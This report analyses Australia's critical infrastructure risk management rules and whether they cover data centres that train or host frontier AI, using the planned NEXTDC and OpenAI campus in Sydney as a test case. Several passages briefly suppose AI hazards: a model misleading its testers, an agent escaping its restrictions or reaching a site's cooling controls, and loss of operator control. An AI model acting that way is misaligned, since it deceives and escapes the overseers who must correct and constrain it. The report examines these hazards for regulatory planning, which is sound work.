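# Critical infrastructure risk management plans and the hazards of training and hosting frontier AI

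## How a critical infrastructure risk management program works

Critical infrastructure means the facilities, networks and systems that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity grids, water supply, hospitals, ports, payment systems and, more recently, data centres. Private companies own and run much of it. They have their own reasons to keep their equipment working, but they carry only part of the loss when it fails. If a power network goes down, the hospitals, banks and households that depend on it can lose far more than its owner loses in sales. Governments pass critical infrastructure laws to deal with this mismatch, often by requiring each operator to write down what could go wrong with its assets, act on what it finds, and report to a regulator.

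Australia's critical infrastructure law is the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (compilation dated 4 June 2026). It covers eleven sectors and names 22 classes of asset. The minister may add other assets that are critical to the country's social or economic stability, defence or national security. In 2022, Parliament added the duty to keep a risk management program. The Department of Home Affairs argued for the program in its *Regulation impact statement* (2022) on the grounds that threats were growing and assets had become more connected and complex. Since December 2025, people in Australia have debated whether a program designed for hackers, floods and bad employees also covers what can go wrong at a data centre that trains or hosts advanced AI.

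The Act sets out the duties but leaves most of a program's content to rules that the minister makes. Clare O'Neil, then Minister for Home Affairs, signed the *Critical infrastructure risk management program Rules* (2023), numbered LIN 23/006, on 31 January 2023. These baseline rules require a program for thirteen kinds of asset, including the "critical data storage or processing asset", the statutory name for data centres and similar services that mainly serve governments or other critical infrastructure operators. Enhanced rules for nine asset classes followed in June 2026, but the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, in *Security of Critical Infrastructure*, lists data centres under the baseline rules only.

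### From context to annual report

Suppose a company in Melbourne runs a data centre that stores patient records for the Victorian health department on a commercial basis. Because the company operates the site and sells the storage, it is the responsible entity, the body accountable for the asset under the Act. It must adopt a written program within six months of the site becoming a critical infrastructure asset.

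The program begins with the asset's "operational context", a phrase that neither the Act nor the rules define. In practice the company would describe what the site does, for whom, and what it needs to keep operating. When the company decides whether to adopt the program, it must also consider whether the document describes links to other critical infrastructure. Here those would be the electricity network that supplies the site and the hospitals that would lose their records if the site failed. The company must likewise consider whether the program sets out a method for assessing risk, the positions responsible for the program, and the circumstances that would prompt a review. A duty to consider these matters is weaker than a duty to include them, but a company that ignores the list altogether breaks the law.

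Under section 30AH of the Act, the company must then identify each hazard that carries a material risk of a relevant impact on the asset. Most of the argument about AI is over how broadly to read "hazard", "material risk" and "relevant impact".

Neither the Act nor the rules define "hazard", although the rules define particular groups of hazards. The word therefore has its ordinary meaning of an event or act that could harm the asset.

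"Relevant impact" does have an exact definition, in section 8G. It means an effect, direct or indirect, on one of four things:

- the availability of the asset, as when an outage puts the patient records out of reach;
- its integrity, as when an intruder alters the storage system;
- its reliability, as when the service keeps dropping out;
- the confidentiality of information about the asset, or of information stored in it, or of the asset itself where the asset is computer data.

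All four relevant impacts concern the asset and its information. If a thief publishes the patient records, the relevant impact is the loss of confidentiality, and the definition does not cover the patients' distress. Parliament protects the public indirectly, by protecting the assets it relies on. This works well enough for a water system, since most of the harm to households comes from the water stopping or going bad.

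Whether a hazard poses a "material risk" depends on its likelihood and the relevant impact it would have if it happened. The Act gives no numerical threshold and no formula for combining the two, so each company applies its own method. An unlikely hazard can still pose a material risk. The explanatory memorandum to the 2020 bill, in a passage that the Australian Logistics Council quotes, gave COVID-19 as its example of an unlikely event that a program would still have to address, because of its effect on staffing and daily operations. A memorandum to an earlier bill is only a guide to what the drafters had in mind, but this one makes it hard for an operator to leave out a severe hazard merely because nobody has seen it happen at a similar site.

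Once the company has found such a hazard, it must minimise or eliminate the risk of the hazard occurring, and mitigate the relevant impact if it occurs anyway. For a flood, raising the backup generators above the flood line would reduce the chance of an outage, and keeping a second copy of the records in another city would limit the damage from one. Both duties apply only "so far as it is reasonably practicable", another phrase the Act does not define. An earlier draft of the provision, which the Council also quotes, put no such limit on mitigation, so the present wording is less demanding for operators.

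After adopting a program, the company must comply with it, review it "on a regular basis" and take all reasonable steps to keep it up to date. Parliament did not set an interval for the reviews. Each duty carries its own penalty. A company that writes a good program and then neglects it is in breach, as is a company with no program.

The Act requires a company's board, council or other governing body to approve an annual report on the program, but not the program itself. The company must deliver the report by 28 September, 90 days after the financial year ends. A data centre operator sends it to the Secretary of the Department of Home Affairs. The required content is fairly limited. The company states whether the program was up to date at the end of the year. It also identifies any hazard that had a significant relevant impact during the year, evaluates how well the program dealt with it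 and outlines any change made as a result, but it need not mention hazards that never occurred.

The yearly cycle does not require operators to submit the program itself to the government, although the Secretary has a general power to demand documents. The public has even less access, because the Act restricts disclosure of any program whose release could endanger the asset or reveal confidential commercial information, which probably includes most programs. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether any Australian data centre's program already covers AI hazards, and both sides of the debate argue mainly from the legal text. The government has published little about practice, and what it has published is not very encouraging. In July 2026 the Office of Impact Analysis (2026), the federal body that vets regulatory proposals, published an assessment that found "limitations in the consistency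 and maturity of current risk management practices across sectors".

An official who sees a program can order the company to change it if satisfied that it has a "serious deficiency", meaning one that poses a material risk to national security, to the defence of Australia, or to the social or economic stability of the country or its people. The company first gets written notice and 14 days to respond. If the official then issues the order, the company has at least another 14 days to fix the program.

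Breaches of these obligations carry fines of up to 200 penalty units for failing to adopt, follow, review or update a program, 150 for failing to report and 250 for ignoring a direction to vary the program. A penalty unit is the amount that Australian law uses to scale its fines, and it has been worth A$364 since 1 July 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026). Corporations face five times the individual maximum. Corrs Chambers Westgarth gave the top penalty for a company with no compliant program as A$330,000, based on the old unit value of A$330; at the new value it is A$364,000. These fines are small compared with the cost of a large data centre. The law firm Lander & Rogers (2026) described a government consultation, which closed on 31 July 2026, on raising the civil penalties and tightening the governance requirements.

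### The four hazard groups and the list of material risks

Sections 8 to 11 of the baseline rules deal with four groups of hazards. According to the law firm HWL Ebsworth, a program should address all hazards that might affect the asset, but it must specifically cover these four. The definitions and main duties below come from the text that the Federal Register of Legislation published in April 2025.

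| Hazard group | What the definition includes | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and information security | A person, authorised or not, who improperly accesses or misuses information or computer systems related to the asset, or who uses a computer to gain unauthorised control or access that might impair it | Follow one of five named security frameworks, or an equivalent |
| Personnel | A critical worker who, through malice or negligence, compromises the asset's function or causes it significant damage | Identify critical workers, assess their suitability before they get access to critical components, manage the risks when staff leave |
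| Supply chain | Malicious people who exploit, misuse or disrupt the supply chain; over-reliance on particular suppliers | Reduce the risks from suppliers' privileged access, from disruption and from major suppliers |
| Physical and natural | Unauthorised access, interference or control to compromise or damage the asset; fire, flood, heatwave, earthquake, space weather, pandemics and the like | Control access to critical components, respond to intrusions, test the security arrangements, limit the effect of natural events |

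Some of the duties are much more specific than others. For cyber hazards, the operator chooses from a list of frameworks that includes the international security standard ISO/IEC 27001, the cybersecurity framework of the US standards agency NIST, and the Essential Eight, a set of basic protections from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. An operator that chooses the Essential Eight needs to reach only "maturity level one". A newly covered data centre has twelve months to do this on top of its first six, and AI developers often replace their leading models in less than those 18 months.

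For personnel hazards, the key terms are "critical component" and "critical worker". A critical component is a part of the asset whose absence, damage or compromise would stop the asset functioning properly or could cause it significant damage. A critical worker is an individual with access to such a component whose absence or compromise could do the same. The responsible entity makes both assessments, so the company in Melbourne decides for itself which machines and staff fall under the tightest controls. It may judge the suitability of those staff through AusCheck, the government's background-checking scheme, or in some other way.

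Section 6 of the rules comes at the problem from a different side. It lists risks that count as material automatically, so that an operator has no need to weigh likelihood against impact before accepting that they belong in the program. The 2023 text had five:

1. a stoppage or major slowdown that goes on for longer than the operator can manage;
2. a substantial loss of access to a critical component, or manipulation of one, whether deliberate or accidental;
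3. interference with operational technology, or with information and communication technology, that the asset needs in order to function;
4. storage, transmission or processing of sensitive operational information outside Australia, such as schematics and configuration details;
5. remote access to the systems that control or monitor the asset's operation.

The *Security of Critical Infrastructure Amendment (2025 Measures No. 1) Rules 2025* added a sixth, which is an impact on the availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality of a data storage system that holds business critical data. Business critical data covers personal information about at least 20,000 people, as well as research, operating and risk management information about a critical infrastructure asset.

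The list is a slightly odd mixture of stoppages, which happen to an asset, and remote access, which many operators choose for convenience. More importantly, the list is not exhaustive, because section 6 defines "material risk" as *including* these items. Each of the hazard definitions uses the same word, so they are not exhaustive either. For example, a cyber hazard includes a person misusing a computer system, and a natural hazard includes fire and flood.

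Section 7, headed "all hazards", imposes a general duty on the operator to have a process to identify the material risks to the asset and to minimise or eliminate them so far as reasonably practicable. Those risks "may include" the ones in section 6, so the operator may also have to deal with a hazard on neither list if it is likely enough and damaging enough to the asset. The rules never mention AI, but that does not exclude AI hazards.

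Operators get less guidance on unlisted hazards, however. An operator guarding against network intruders has a published framework to follow, and an inspector can compare its practice with that framework. If a hazard falls only under section 7, the operator has to notice it unprompted, choose a method for judging its likelihood and impact, and decide what response is reasonable. Two competent companies could do this in good faith and end up with very different programs.

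Most of the definitions also describe human actions, which matters for AI. The cyber definition refers to "a person", the personnel definition to "a critical worker", and the supply chain definition to "malicious people both internal and external". The physical security definition names no actor, but it covers interference "to compromise the proper function of the asset", which suggests someone acting with a purpose. The exceptions are natural events and over-reliance on suppliers. None of the examples describes software taking harmful actions that no person directed.

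Some of these phrases exclude such software. The Act defines a critical worker as an individual who is an employee, intern, contractor or subcontractor, and a computer program can't be any of these. The cyber definition is more open to argument because the word "includes" lets it cover more than its own example, though it is unclear how much more. Under section 6, accidental manipulation of a critical component is a material risk regardless of who or what causes it, and so is interference with essential computer systems. A program that shut down a site's cooling controls without anyone's instruction would therefore create a listed material risk, but would fit awkwardly into each of the four hazard groups.

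### How developers train and host a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. It is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called model weights. Training sets these weights. The developer's software gives the model a piece of text with the continuation hidden, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this across a vast body of text, using thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months. In later rounds, the developer rewards the model for useful answers and for finishing tasks. Because nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line or can reliably infer it from the weights, developers test their models heavily, and are still sometimes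 surprised by them.

The finished weights are computer files, and anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model. Hosting means loading the weights onto a data centre's computers and running the model there, so that users can reach it over a network. A hosted model might only answer questions, but developers increasingly also let models run as agents that can write and execute code, use other software and pursue a task over many steps with little supervision.

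Training and hosting a frontier model may involve up to three kinds of company. A landlord provides the building, electricity, cooling and guards. A cloud provider owns the computers inside and rents out their use. A developer designs and trains the model, holds the weights and chooses the safeguards. Sometimes one company fills all three roles, and sometimes three companies contract with one another. Under the Act, the responsible entity for a covered data centre is the company that owns or operates the asset and provides data storage or processing commercially. That may well be the landlord or the cloud provider, in which case the company legally required to identify hazards knows less about the model than the developer does.

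### Whether existing programs cover AI hazards

Global Shield Australia, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce global catastrophic risk, raised the issue with the government's independent review of the Act in its *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (20 December 2025). It argued that training and hosting AI models creates hazards specific to AI, including loss of control, where a model behaves in ways its operators cannot predict, monitor or constrain. It said that without clear guidance, operators may fail to identify or address these hazards under the existing rules.

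Section 6's list of material risks is open-ended, though the submission makes it sound closed by describing the section as specifying the risks that operators need to address. The concern about guidance remains, because an open-ended duty works only if the people who write the programs think of the hazard. A data centre company that has spent twenty years on fire, power and intruders may not think of an AI hazard. The submission does not cite any program that left one out, but the secrecy around programs would make such an example hard to find.

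AI hazards are also too varied for a single answer. A cooling failure, a theft of model weights and an agent that escapes its restrictions have different causes, different victims and different people who could stop them. How far a program covers each hazard depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Does the hazard fit one of the four named groups, or does it fall only under the general duty in section 7? A burglar who carries off a server fits a named group without any strain. A model that misleads the people testing it does not obviously fit anywhere.

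2. Does the hazard harm the asset, or only people outside it? Relevant impact covers the asset and its information and nothing else. A water plant that poisons its customers has lost the integrity of its own service, so the harm to outsiders shows up as harm to the asset. A data centre can run without a fault, with every light green, while a model inside it helps someone attack a bank. The power to order changes to a program complicates the picture a little, since a "serious deficiency" depends on risk to the country and its people. An official might try to use it against a program that ignored such outward harm. The company could reply that its program was never supposed to deal with anything except relevant impacts on its own asset, and on the wording of section 30AH that seems the stronger argument.

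3. Do the rules set a specific control for the hazard? A hazard can belong to a named group and still get little from it. An operator might follow the chosen cyber framework to the letter and take no measure designed for model weights, because the framework's authors wrote it for information systems in general. The minister has the power to go further and make rules under which a particular action counts as minimising or mitigating a particular hazard. A rule of that kind would tell operators what is enough.

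4. Can the responsible entity act on the hazard? Every substantive duty to minimise or mitigate stops at what is reasonably practicable, and companies take that limit seriously. When the Department of Home Affairs consulted on the enhanced rules in 2026, respondents repeatedly told it that obligations should match what an entity "can reasonably control and influence". For an AI data centre the answer depends heavily on which company is the responsible entity. A developer that runs its own site can retrain the model, restrict its tools or withdraw it from users. A landlord with no login to the tenant's computers can do none of those things, and cannot even see what the model is doing, though it can write conditions into the lease and, in the last resort, cut the power.

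## Whether the law reaches a planned AI campus in Sydney

A site needs a risk management program only if it is a critical infrastructure asset. Whether a data centre is one depends mainly on who its customers are, and a site that trains or hosts frontier models may not have the customers that would qualify it. The best-known Australian example is a campus that is planned but not yet built.

On 5 December 2025 NEXTDC, an Australian company that builds data centres and rents out space in them, agreed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT. According to NEXTDC's *Building the Next Generation of Sovereign AI infrastructure in Australia* (2025), the two companies would work together to plan, develop and operate an AI campus at a site called S7 in Eastern Creek, western Sydney. The campus would include a large cluster of GPUs, the specialised chips that train and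 run AI models. OpenAI said it intended to be an early buyer of capacity there.

NEXTDC's *S7 Sydney Data Centre* gives the planned IT capacity, the power available to the computers, as more than 550 megawatts (MW). The state planning application in the NSW Planning Portal's *NEXTDC S7 Data Centre, Eastern Creek* describes three two-storey buildings, an on-site substation, 340 backup diesel generators and an operational capacity of 612 MW. The 612 MW figure probably includes power for cooling and other support equipment.

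The project is now on hold. In August 2026 planning work was still under way, according to NEXTDC's *FY26 Record Results and Record FY27 Growth Guidance* (2026). In October the company cut its forecasts because of power supply delays at a Melbourne site, and its shares fell 42%, as Ganglani reported in *Community opposition just cost Australia's NextDC 42% of its market value* (2026). NEXTDC's *FY27 Guidance Upgrade* (2026), dated 20 November, lists S7 among "uncontracted development projects" that "remain on hold", so nearly a year after the memorandum S7 had no binding customer contract, from OpenAI or anyone else. The company will put new money into a project only once it has customer contracts, funding, and sufficiently advanced power and planning arrangements. The campus may never go ahead as announced, but it is still a useful test because the announcements supply enough facts to apply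 the law to, and another developer could propose something similar.

### The customer test in section 12F

Under section 12F of the Act, an asset is a "critical data storage or processing asset" only if a company that provides data storage or processing commercially owns or operates it and uses it "wholly or primarily" to serve certain customers. These customers can be Commonwealth, state or territory government bodies, or responsible entities for other critical infrastructure assets, such as banks and hospitals. For responsible entities, the service must relate to business critical data. The provider must also know that it is serving such customers, so the Act requires critical infrastructure operators to notify a commercial provider that stores or processes their business critical data.

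Good Ancestors' *Extending SOCI Act Coverage to AI Infrastructure* argues that S7 would probably fall outside this definition. The Australian charity submitted the paper to the independent review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure (SOCI) Act on 22 December 2025. It argues that a data centre that trains a general-purpose model is making a product that banks, departments and everyone else may use later, rather than serving a bank or department. A data centre that hosts such a model may serve such a varied public that no protected group is its main customer. The charity adds that the definition of business critical data assumes a site that stores other people's records, whereas an AI site may hold only model weights.

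The argument about customers is strong, especially for training. Suppose OpenAI rented a hall at S7 and trained a model there for four months. NEXTDC's customer would be OpenAI, which is not a government body and, on these facts, is not responsible for any critical infrastructure asset. Even if a hospital later depended on the finished model, the hall would never have stored or processed anything for the hospital.

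Hosting is slightly more open to dispute. When a public servant types a question into a hosted model, the chips at S7 process it, which looks much like data processing for a government. But the test in section 12F is the asset's main use, and the public servant's questions would be mixed with those of students, programmers and small businesses. Although the Act gives no percentage for "primarily", a developer that sells to the whole economy would rarely qualify on any ordinary reading. The clear exception would be a hall that OpenAI reserved for a government-only version of its model.

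Such a hall is plausible. TechInformed's *NEXTDC partners with OpenAI on Sydney AI campus* described S7 as a facility for sensitive work in government, defence, finance and healthcare, and Information Age's *OpenAI NextDC ink 7b Australian data centre deal* reported that organisations other than OpenAI would also be able to use it.

These tenants might change the answer, depending on how much of the site they took. If OpenAI rented 300 of the 550 MW, the other tenants would share about 45% of the power, so they would not be the main users by power even if they were all government departments and banks. If OpenAI took 100 MW and government departments took 400, the campus would probably qualify.

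Whether the law reaches the campus also depends on what counts as the asset. The Act defines "asset" broadly enough to include a single facility or computer as well as a whole site. A building that NEXTDC rented only to the Department of Defence could be a critical infrastructure asset while OpenAI's building next door was not. NEXTDC would have to write a program for the Defence building. It might treat a fire or an intruder in OpenAI's building as a hazard to the Defence building, but the Act would not require it to protect OpenAI's models for their own sake.

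Good Ancestors' argument about data is weaker. Government customers bring a site within section 12F whether or not the data is business critical. For banks and hospitals the data must be business critical, but their use of a hosted model could easily meet that requirement, since personal information about 20,000 people is enough. A bank that ran its customer enquiries through a model at S7 would pass that number quickly. An AI site is also likely to hold more than weights, because training requires a huge store of text, much of it about identifiable people, and hosting involves users' questions, files and account details.

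It is harder to say whether the weights themselves count. Good Ancestors calls them "complex algorithms" and doubts that they contain information in the sense the definition needs. The definition depends on what the information is about, so being data in the everyday sense is not enough. Weights might still count because models memorise some of their training text, and researchers have extracted names and contact details from them. A set of weights might therefore contain personal information about 20,000 people, though proving it would require a research project.

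A better argument starts from the part of the definition that covers information needed to operate a critical infrastructure asset. If an electricity network relied on a model adapted to its own equipment to balance supply, that model's weights could well qualify as business critical data, but those of a general-purpose model its staff used to draft emails would not. So a frontier model's weights, probably the most valuable files on the site, would qualify only in special circumstances. This makes little difference for S7, since the customer test would probably exclude the campus anyway.

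The regulator, the Department of Home Affairs, conceded in its consultation paper *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026) that significant facilities can fall outside section 12F because they lack the customers the section requires or because a customer never sent the required notice. Submissions on the paper closed on 31 July 2026. Jill Slay, who conducted the independent review, had already supported examining possible gaps in coverage, including AI infrastructure and services, and assets still under construction. The government accepted all six of the review's recommendations in principle.

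Under the present test, NEXTDC could still keep a program voluntarily, and TechInformed described the campus as "aligned" with the Act. But the department could not fine the company for neglecting a voluntary program. The minister could use the general power to add assets to the Act to cover S7 or sites like it, but that would take a deliberate decision.

The government has also published *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers*, a guide for companies proposing new projects. It covers the national interest, security and resilience, and sustainable development. According to the department, these expectations create no obligations under the Act and do not affect whether a site is critical.

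The state's planning conditions are firmer, but they cover energy and water use, not stolen weights or a model that its operator can't control. A Reuters review of 35 data centre applications in New South Wales, carried by GDN Online, found that the OpenAI and NEXTDC project must commit to a fixed limit on PUE, the ratio of a site's total power use to the power its computers use, and specify how much water it will need.

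### Four proposed routes into the Act

The department's main answer is Measure 8 in the consultation paper, which would replace the customer test and its notices with four alternative tests. Most companies could then work out their status from their own buildings, services and certificates. A company that met more than one test would still have only one set of obligations. Britain also uses capacity, while Singapore considers how many businesses a disruption would affect.

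| Pathway | Proposed test | Application to S7 |
|---|---|---|
| Facility | A shared or externally provided data centre, with 1 MW of rated IT load as the starting point for consultation | Covered, if NEXTDC owns the campus and rents it out |
| Service | A commercial data storage or processing service above a certain scale in Australia | Might cover OpenAI's hosting, but not its training |
| Certification | A current certificate to host sensitive government information | Depends on whether NEXTDC obtains one that covers S7 |
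| Ministerial designation | A supplier to government that the other pathways miss and whose failure could have significant consequences for government | Available only if government depends on services from the site |

At 550 MW, S7 would be 550 times the 1 MW starting point for the facility pathway. The department admits that 1 MW is low by industry norms, since commercial sites typically run from about 15 MW to well over 100 MW. It says the main drawback is that 1 MW could draw in small providers and new entrants, and that a higher threshold would significantly cut the number of regulated companies. A threshold of 100 MW would still include S7, so the choice matters much more to small data centre companies than to a frontier AI campus. The department also intends to leave the exact number to the rules and consult on those separately, so the submissions of July 2026 could not settle it.

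Electrical capacity is an imperfect guide to AI hazards. Training a frontier model takes a very large site, but a copy of the finished weights can run on far fewer machines, possibly with less than 1 MW. A small data centre could therefore hold weights that a foreign intelligence service would very much want and still fall below the threshold.

The department has asked how to measure IT load, which could mean design, installed, contracted or operational capacity. For a new campus, this choice could matter more than the threshold. S7 has a design capacity of 550 MW but no contracted or operational capacity. Under an operational measure, a developer could spend months installing chips before the site came under the Act. A design measure could bring the site in earlier, but only if the rules treated an unfinished campus as a facility.

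Under Measure 8, several buildings would count as one facility if they operated as a single unit. Shared infrastructure and integrated security would suggest that they did, but common ownership or mere closeness would not be enough. The three buildings at S7 would have a substation on site and would each far exceed 1 MW, so NEXTDC would have to write at least one program in any case, and the rule would affect only how many. OpenAI's building would be covered even if the Defence building did not exist.

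A more serious gap is that the facility pathway would exclude internal systems that a company uses solely for its own purposes. The pathway is for "shared, colocation or otherwise externally provided facilities" (colocation means that customers put their own computers in someone else's building). If OpenAI rented every hall at S7 from NEXTDC, the campus would still be externally provided. If OpenAI instead bought the land, built the same campus and used it only to train its own models, it could argue that the campus was an internal system. The department may have had ordinary company server rooms in mind, which would not normally be as large as 550 MW, but the proposed exclusion has no upper limit. Coverage would therefore depend on who owned the building, even if the chips, the model and the hazards were the same.

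The service pathway might cover some of these cases, because it would apply whether or not the provider ran the building. It would include cloud companies, managed hosting, backup services and "comparable" providers above a threshold, which the rules might set by revenue, customers, data volume or employees. OpenAI's hosting could fairly be called comparable, since its customers send in data and receive the processed result. But OpenAI could answer that it sells software, and the department does not want to include ordinary software licensing or services that handle data only incidentally.

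For foreign companies the measure would be Australian revenue or something similar, so a Sydney campus that mostly served users in Asia might count as small. A site that only trained models would have no hosting customers to count. If the developer also owned that site, neither the facility pathway nor the service pathway would clearly cover it.

Certification is more complicated, because the law already gives some certified companies an exemption. Officials use the Commonwealth's Hosting Certification Framework to certify providers as suitable to handle sensitive government information. The department proposes to treat such a certificate as proof that a provider is significant enough to regulate. It has not decided whether regulation should then cover only the certified facility or service, or the provider more broadly. Under the broader option, a certificate for one NEXTDC data centre might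 affect the company's obligations at S7.

Certain certified providers, however, do not have to keep a risk management program. Unless the government changes this exemption, the same certificate could bring a company under the Act and excuse it from the program. The exemption is reasonable when it spares a company from proving twice that it protects government records. It is much harder to defend for a data centre hosting frontier models, because a certificate for handling government information is not designed to show that anyone has considered the risk of a model acting outside its operator's control.

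The consultation paper's options are to amend the exemption, move it into a general exemptions framework, or apply the program duties directly and use the certification scheme for whatever those duties don't cover. The general framework looks the most promising for AI sites. It would grant exemptions only where another regime achieved "substantially equivalent or stronger outcomes" for the same asset, entity, function or risk, and those exemptions could be partial. NEXTDC might then meet the duties on government data with a certificate but still have to address AI hazards in its program.

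Ministerial designation would be a narrow reserve power. It could cover a campus that OpenAI built and owned, if departments came to rely on models hosted there and losing them would seriously impair government. It would not suit a site used only for training, however dangerous the model, because it would apply only if the provider supplied services to government.

Good Ancestors proposed a more direct solution, that section 12F name data centres that train or operate general-purpose models intended for widespread use. Coverage could depend on model size, the computing power used, or the consequences of disruption or malfunction. The proposal would cover a training campus regardless of who owned it, but it would be harder to apply than a capacity test because a landlord knows how many megawatts its building can supply but may not know what a tenant is training. A threshold based on model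 size could also go out of date quickly. A smaller change would keep the facility pathway but prevent sites that train or host frontier models from using the exclusion for internal systems.

### Duties for a developer that rents a hall

If NEXTDC owned S7 and rented part of it to OpenAI, Measure 8 would probably make NEXTDC the responsible entity for the facility. It would write its program under the baseline rules and would have to identify hazards in halls where another company runs the computers.

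NEXTDC's existing contracts suggest that this division is realistic. In 2026 the company decided to classify its long-term agreements with very large customers at two other sites, M3 in Melbourne and S4 in Sydney, as operating leases. In accounting terms, a lease gives the customer the right to control the use of the property. This accounting treatment shows how much control a landlord may hand over, but it doesn't determine who controls the asset under the Act.

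Measure 17 is the department's proposal for companies that have practical control over an asset without being its responsible entity. Such a company would be a "relevant operator" if it had real authority over the asset or a critical function, such as the ability to configure, disable or restore it, and if the responsible entity depended on the company's use of that authority to keep the asset running or secure.

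OpenAI would probably have the authority, at least over the computers in its hall. Whether the asset depends on OpenAI is more doubtful. If the asset is the building with its power and cooling, NEXTDC could keep it running while OpenAI's hall was shut down. If the asset includes the GPU cluster, its security would depend heavily on how OpenAI configured it and who had the passwords. The memorandum's reference to joint "operation" of the campus would help the case for treating OpenAI as a relevant operator. But the department's examples are outsourced operators, equipment manufacturers and managed service providers, which all work for the responsible entity, whereas OpenAI would be its customer. The department does say that practical control should count for more than the label in a contract. A worked example about an AI tenant would remove most of the doubt.

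As a relevant operator, OpenAI would have three main duties, which the department could enforce against it directly. It would have to cooperate with NEXTDC's program so far as reasonably practicable, including by giving reasonable access to information, systems and staff. It would have to tell NEXTDC without unreasonable delay about events that could materially affect the asset. It could not do anything that it knew, or ought reasonably to have known, would materially compromise the asset's security, integrity, availability or operation. If a ministerial direction required action inside the hall, the government could address it to OpenAI rather than go through NEXTDC.

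These duties would partly make up for how little NEXTDC, as landlord, can see of OpenAI's models, because OpenAI would have to warn it if, for instance, an agent got into the cooling controls. NEXTDC would also have to maintain suitable arrangements with OpenAI, most likely through the lease, covering matters such as oversight, testing and incident response. If OpenAI refused reasonable terms, a limited safe harbour would excuse NEXTDC for lacking these arrangements, provided that it had asked for them in writing, adopted a plan for the remaining risk and disclosed the problem in its annual reporting. NEXTDC would still have to meet its other duties.

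OpenAI itself would not have to write a program merely because it was a relevant operator. It would also have no duty under Measure 17 to report harm that a model did only to people outside S7.

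## Power, cooling and chip supply failures at an AI data centre

If the Act covered S7, much of NEXTDC's program would deal with fires, heatwaves, intruders and unreliable suppliers. The drafters of the baseline rules had these hazards in mind, and the categories fit an AI site fairly well. But they do much less to address the harm a very large site can do to the electricity network when it suddenly stops drawing power.

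### Fire, heat and physical attack

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, a data centre that runs systems for the South Korean government. *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (MLex, 2025) reports that a lithium-ion battery had exploded. The fire destroyed 96 core systems, and officials shut down another 551. *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) reports that the government expected to need up to a month to recover the 96.

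By 9 October the government had raised its count of halted systems to 709 and restored 27.2% of them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025) reported that about 450 were back two weeks later, so more than a third were still down nearly four weeks after the fire. Poor backup arrangements probably explain much of the delay. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server ready to take over, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*.

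The baseline rules would cover a fire like this at S7. Their definition of a natural hazard includes fire, whatever its cause, so an exploding battery probably counts. Even if the word "natural" excluded it, section 6(a) makes a stoppage or major slowdown for an "unmanageable period" a material risk. The harm would be to the asset's availability, and NEXTDC could do a lot to reduce it because it would choose the batteries, the fire suppression and the layout of the rooms. The rules are weaker on specific controls, since section 11, on physical and natural hazards, does not require standby servers or a second site.

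Heatwaves are on the same list as fire. They matter more at an AI site than at an ordinary data centre because AI servers use more power per rack and turn nearly all of it into heat, so they overheat sooner when cooling stops. The chillers and pumps would be critical components, since the campus could not function without them. NEXTDC would own them, but the amount of heat they had to remove would depend on what OpenAI was running. A sensible program would include an agreement with OpenAI about who slows the chips down on very hot days.

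In its submission, Good Ancestors imagined a deliberate version of this failure, in which saboteurs disable the cooling and power of a Tasmanian data centre at the height of summer. The servers overheat, and within hours a frontier model goes offline. Hospital diagnostic tools and bank fraud detection fail with it. The scenario is a good argument for bringing such a site under the Act, partly because the government could then direct the data centre during the crisis under section 35AQ, which it cannot do with a site outside the Act. The case for writing new hazard categories is weak, since the operator of a covered site would already have to control access to the cooling and power equipment and test its security.

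Those controls suit an intruder who comes through a door, but several attacks in 2026 came by air. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, said in March that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third, in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). The Iranian strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage. Kahn (2026) described outages in banking and payments. AWS expected the recovery to be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in September that some customers never got their data back.

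In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70% of normal after the strike on a site at Sasovo, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*. Another strike hit a 63 MW campus in Kaluga, the largest in the country according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. S7's planned capacity is almost nine times as large, so a single attack there could disable far more computing power.

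A drone strike fits the physical security group because the definition covers interference that compromises an asset's function. Access controls would not stop a drone, and nobody could reasonably expect NEXTDC to run air defences. But NEXTDC could separate the halls so that one hit would not disable them all, and help its tenants keep copies of important files in another city. Such an attack on Sydney is currently unlikely, but its effect could be severe enough to make it a material risk, so NEXTDC should at least assess it.

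### Interrupted training and interrupted hosting

The consequences of an outage depend heavily on whether the computers were training a model or hosting one. During training, developers regularly save a copy of the partly trained weights, called a checkpoint. If the power fails, they lose the work done since the last checkpoint and resume from there. A week's outage would leave very expensive chips idle and delay the model, but no hospital or bank would be relying on that model yet. The developer's worst case is a fire that also destroys the checkpoints, which could erase months of work. Keeping a second copy elsewhere costs little compared with the training run.

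When a hosted model goes down, its users lose the service immediately. The developer can load the same weights at another data centre, but only if it has enough free chips there. Yandex moved its work to other sites after the Sasovo strike, but still had to warn customers that they might have trouble creating new cloud resources. A frontier developer would find this harder, because its model needs specialised chips that are usually in use. A complete standby cluster would duplicate the most expensive part of the site, so the "reasonably practicable" standard seems unlikely to require one.

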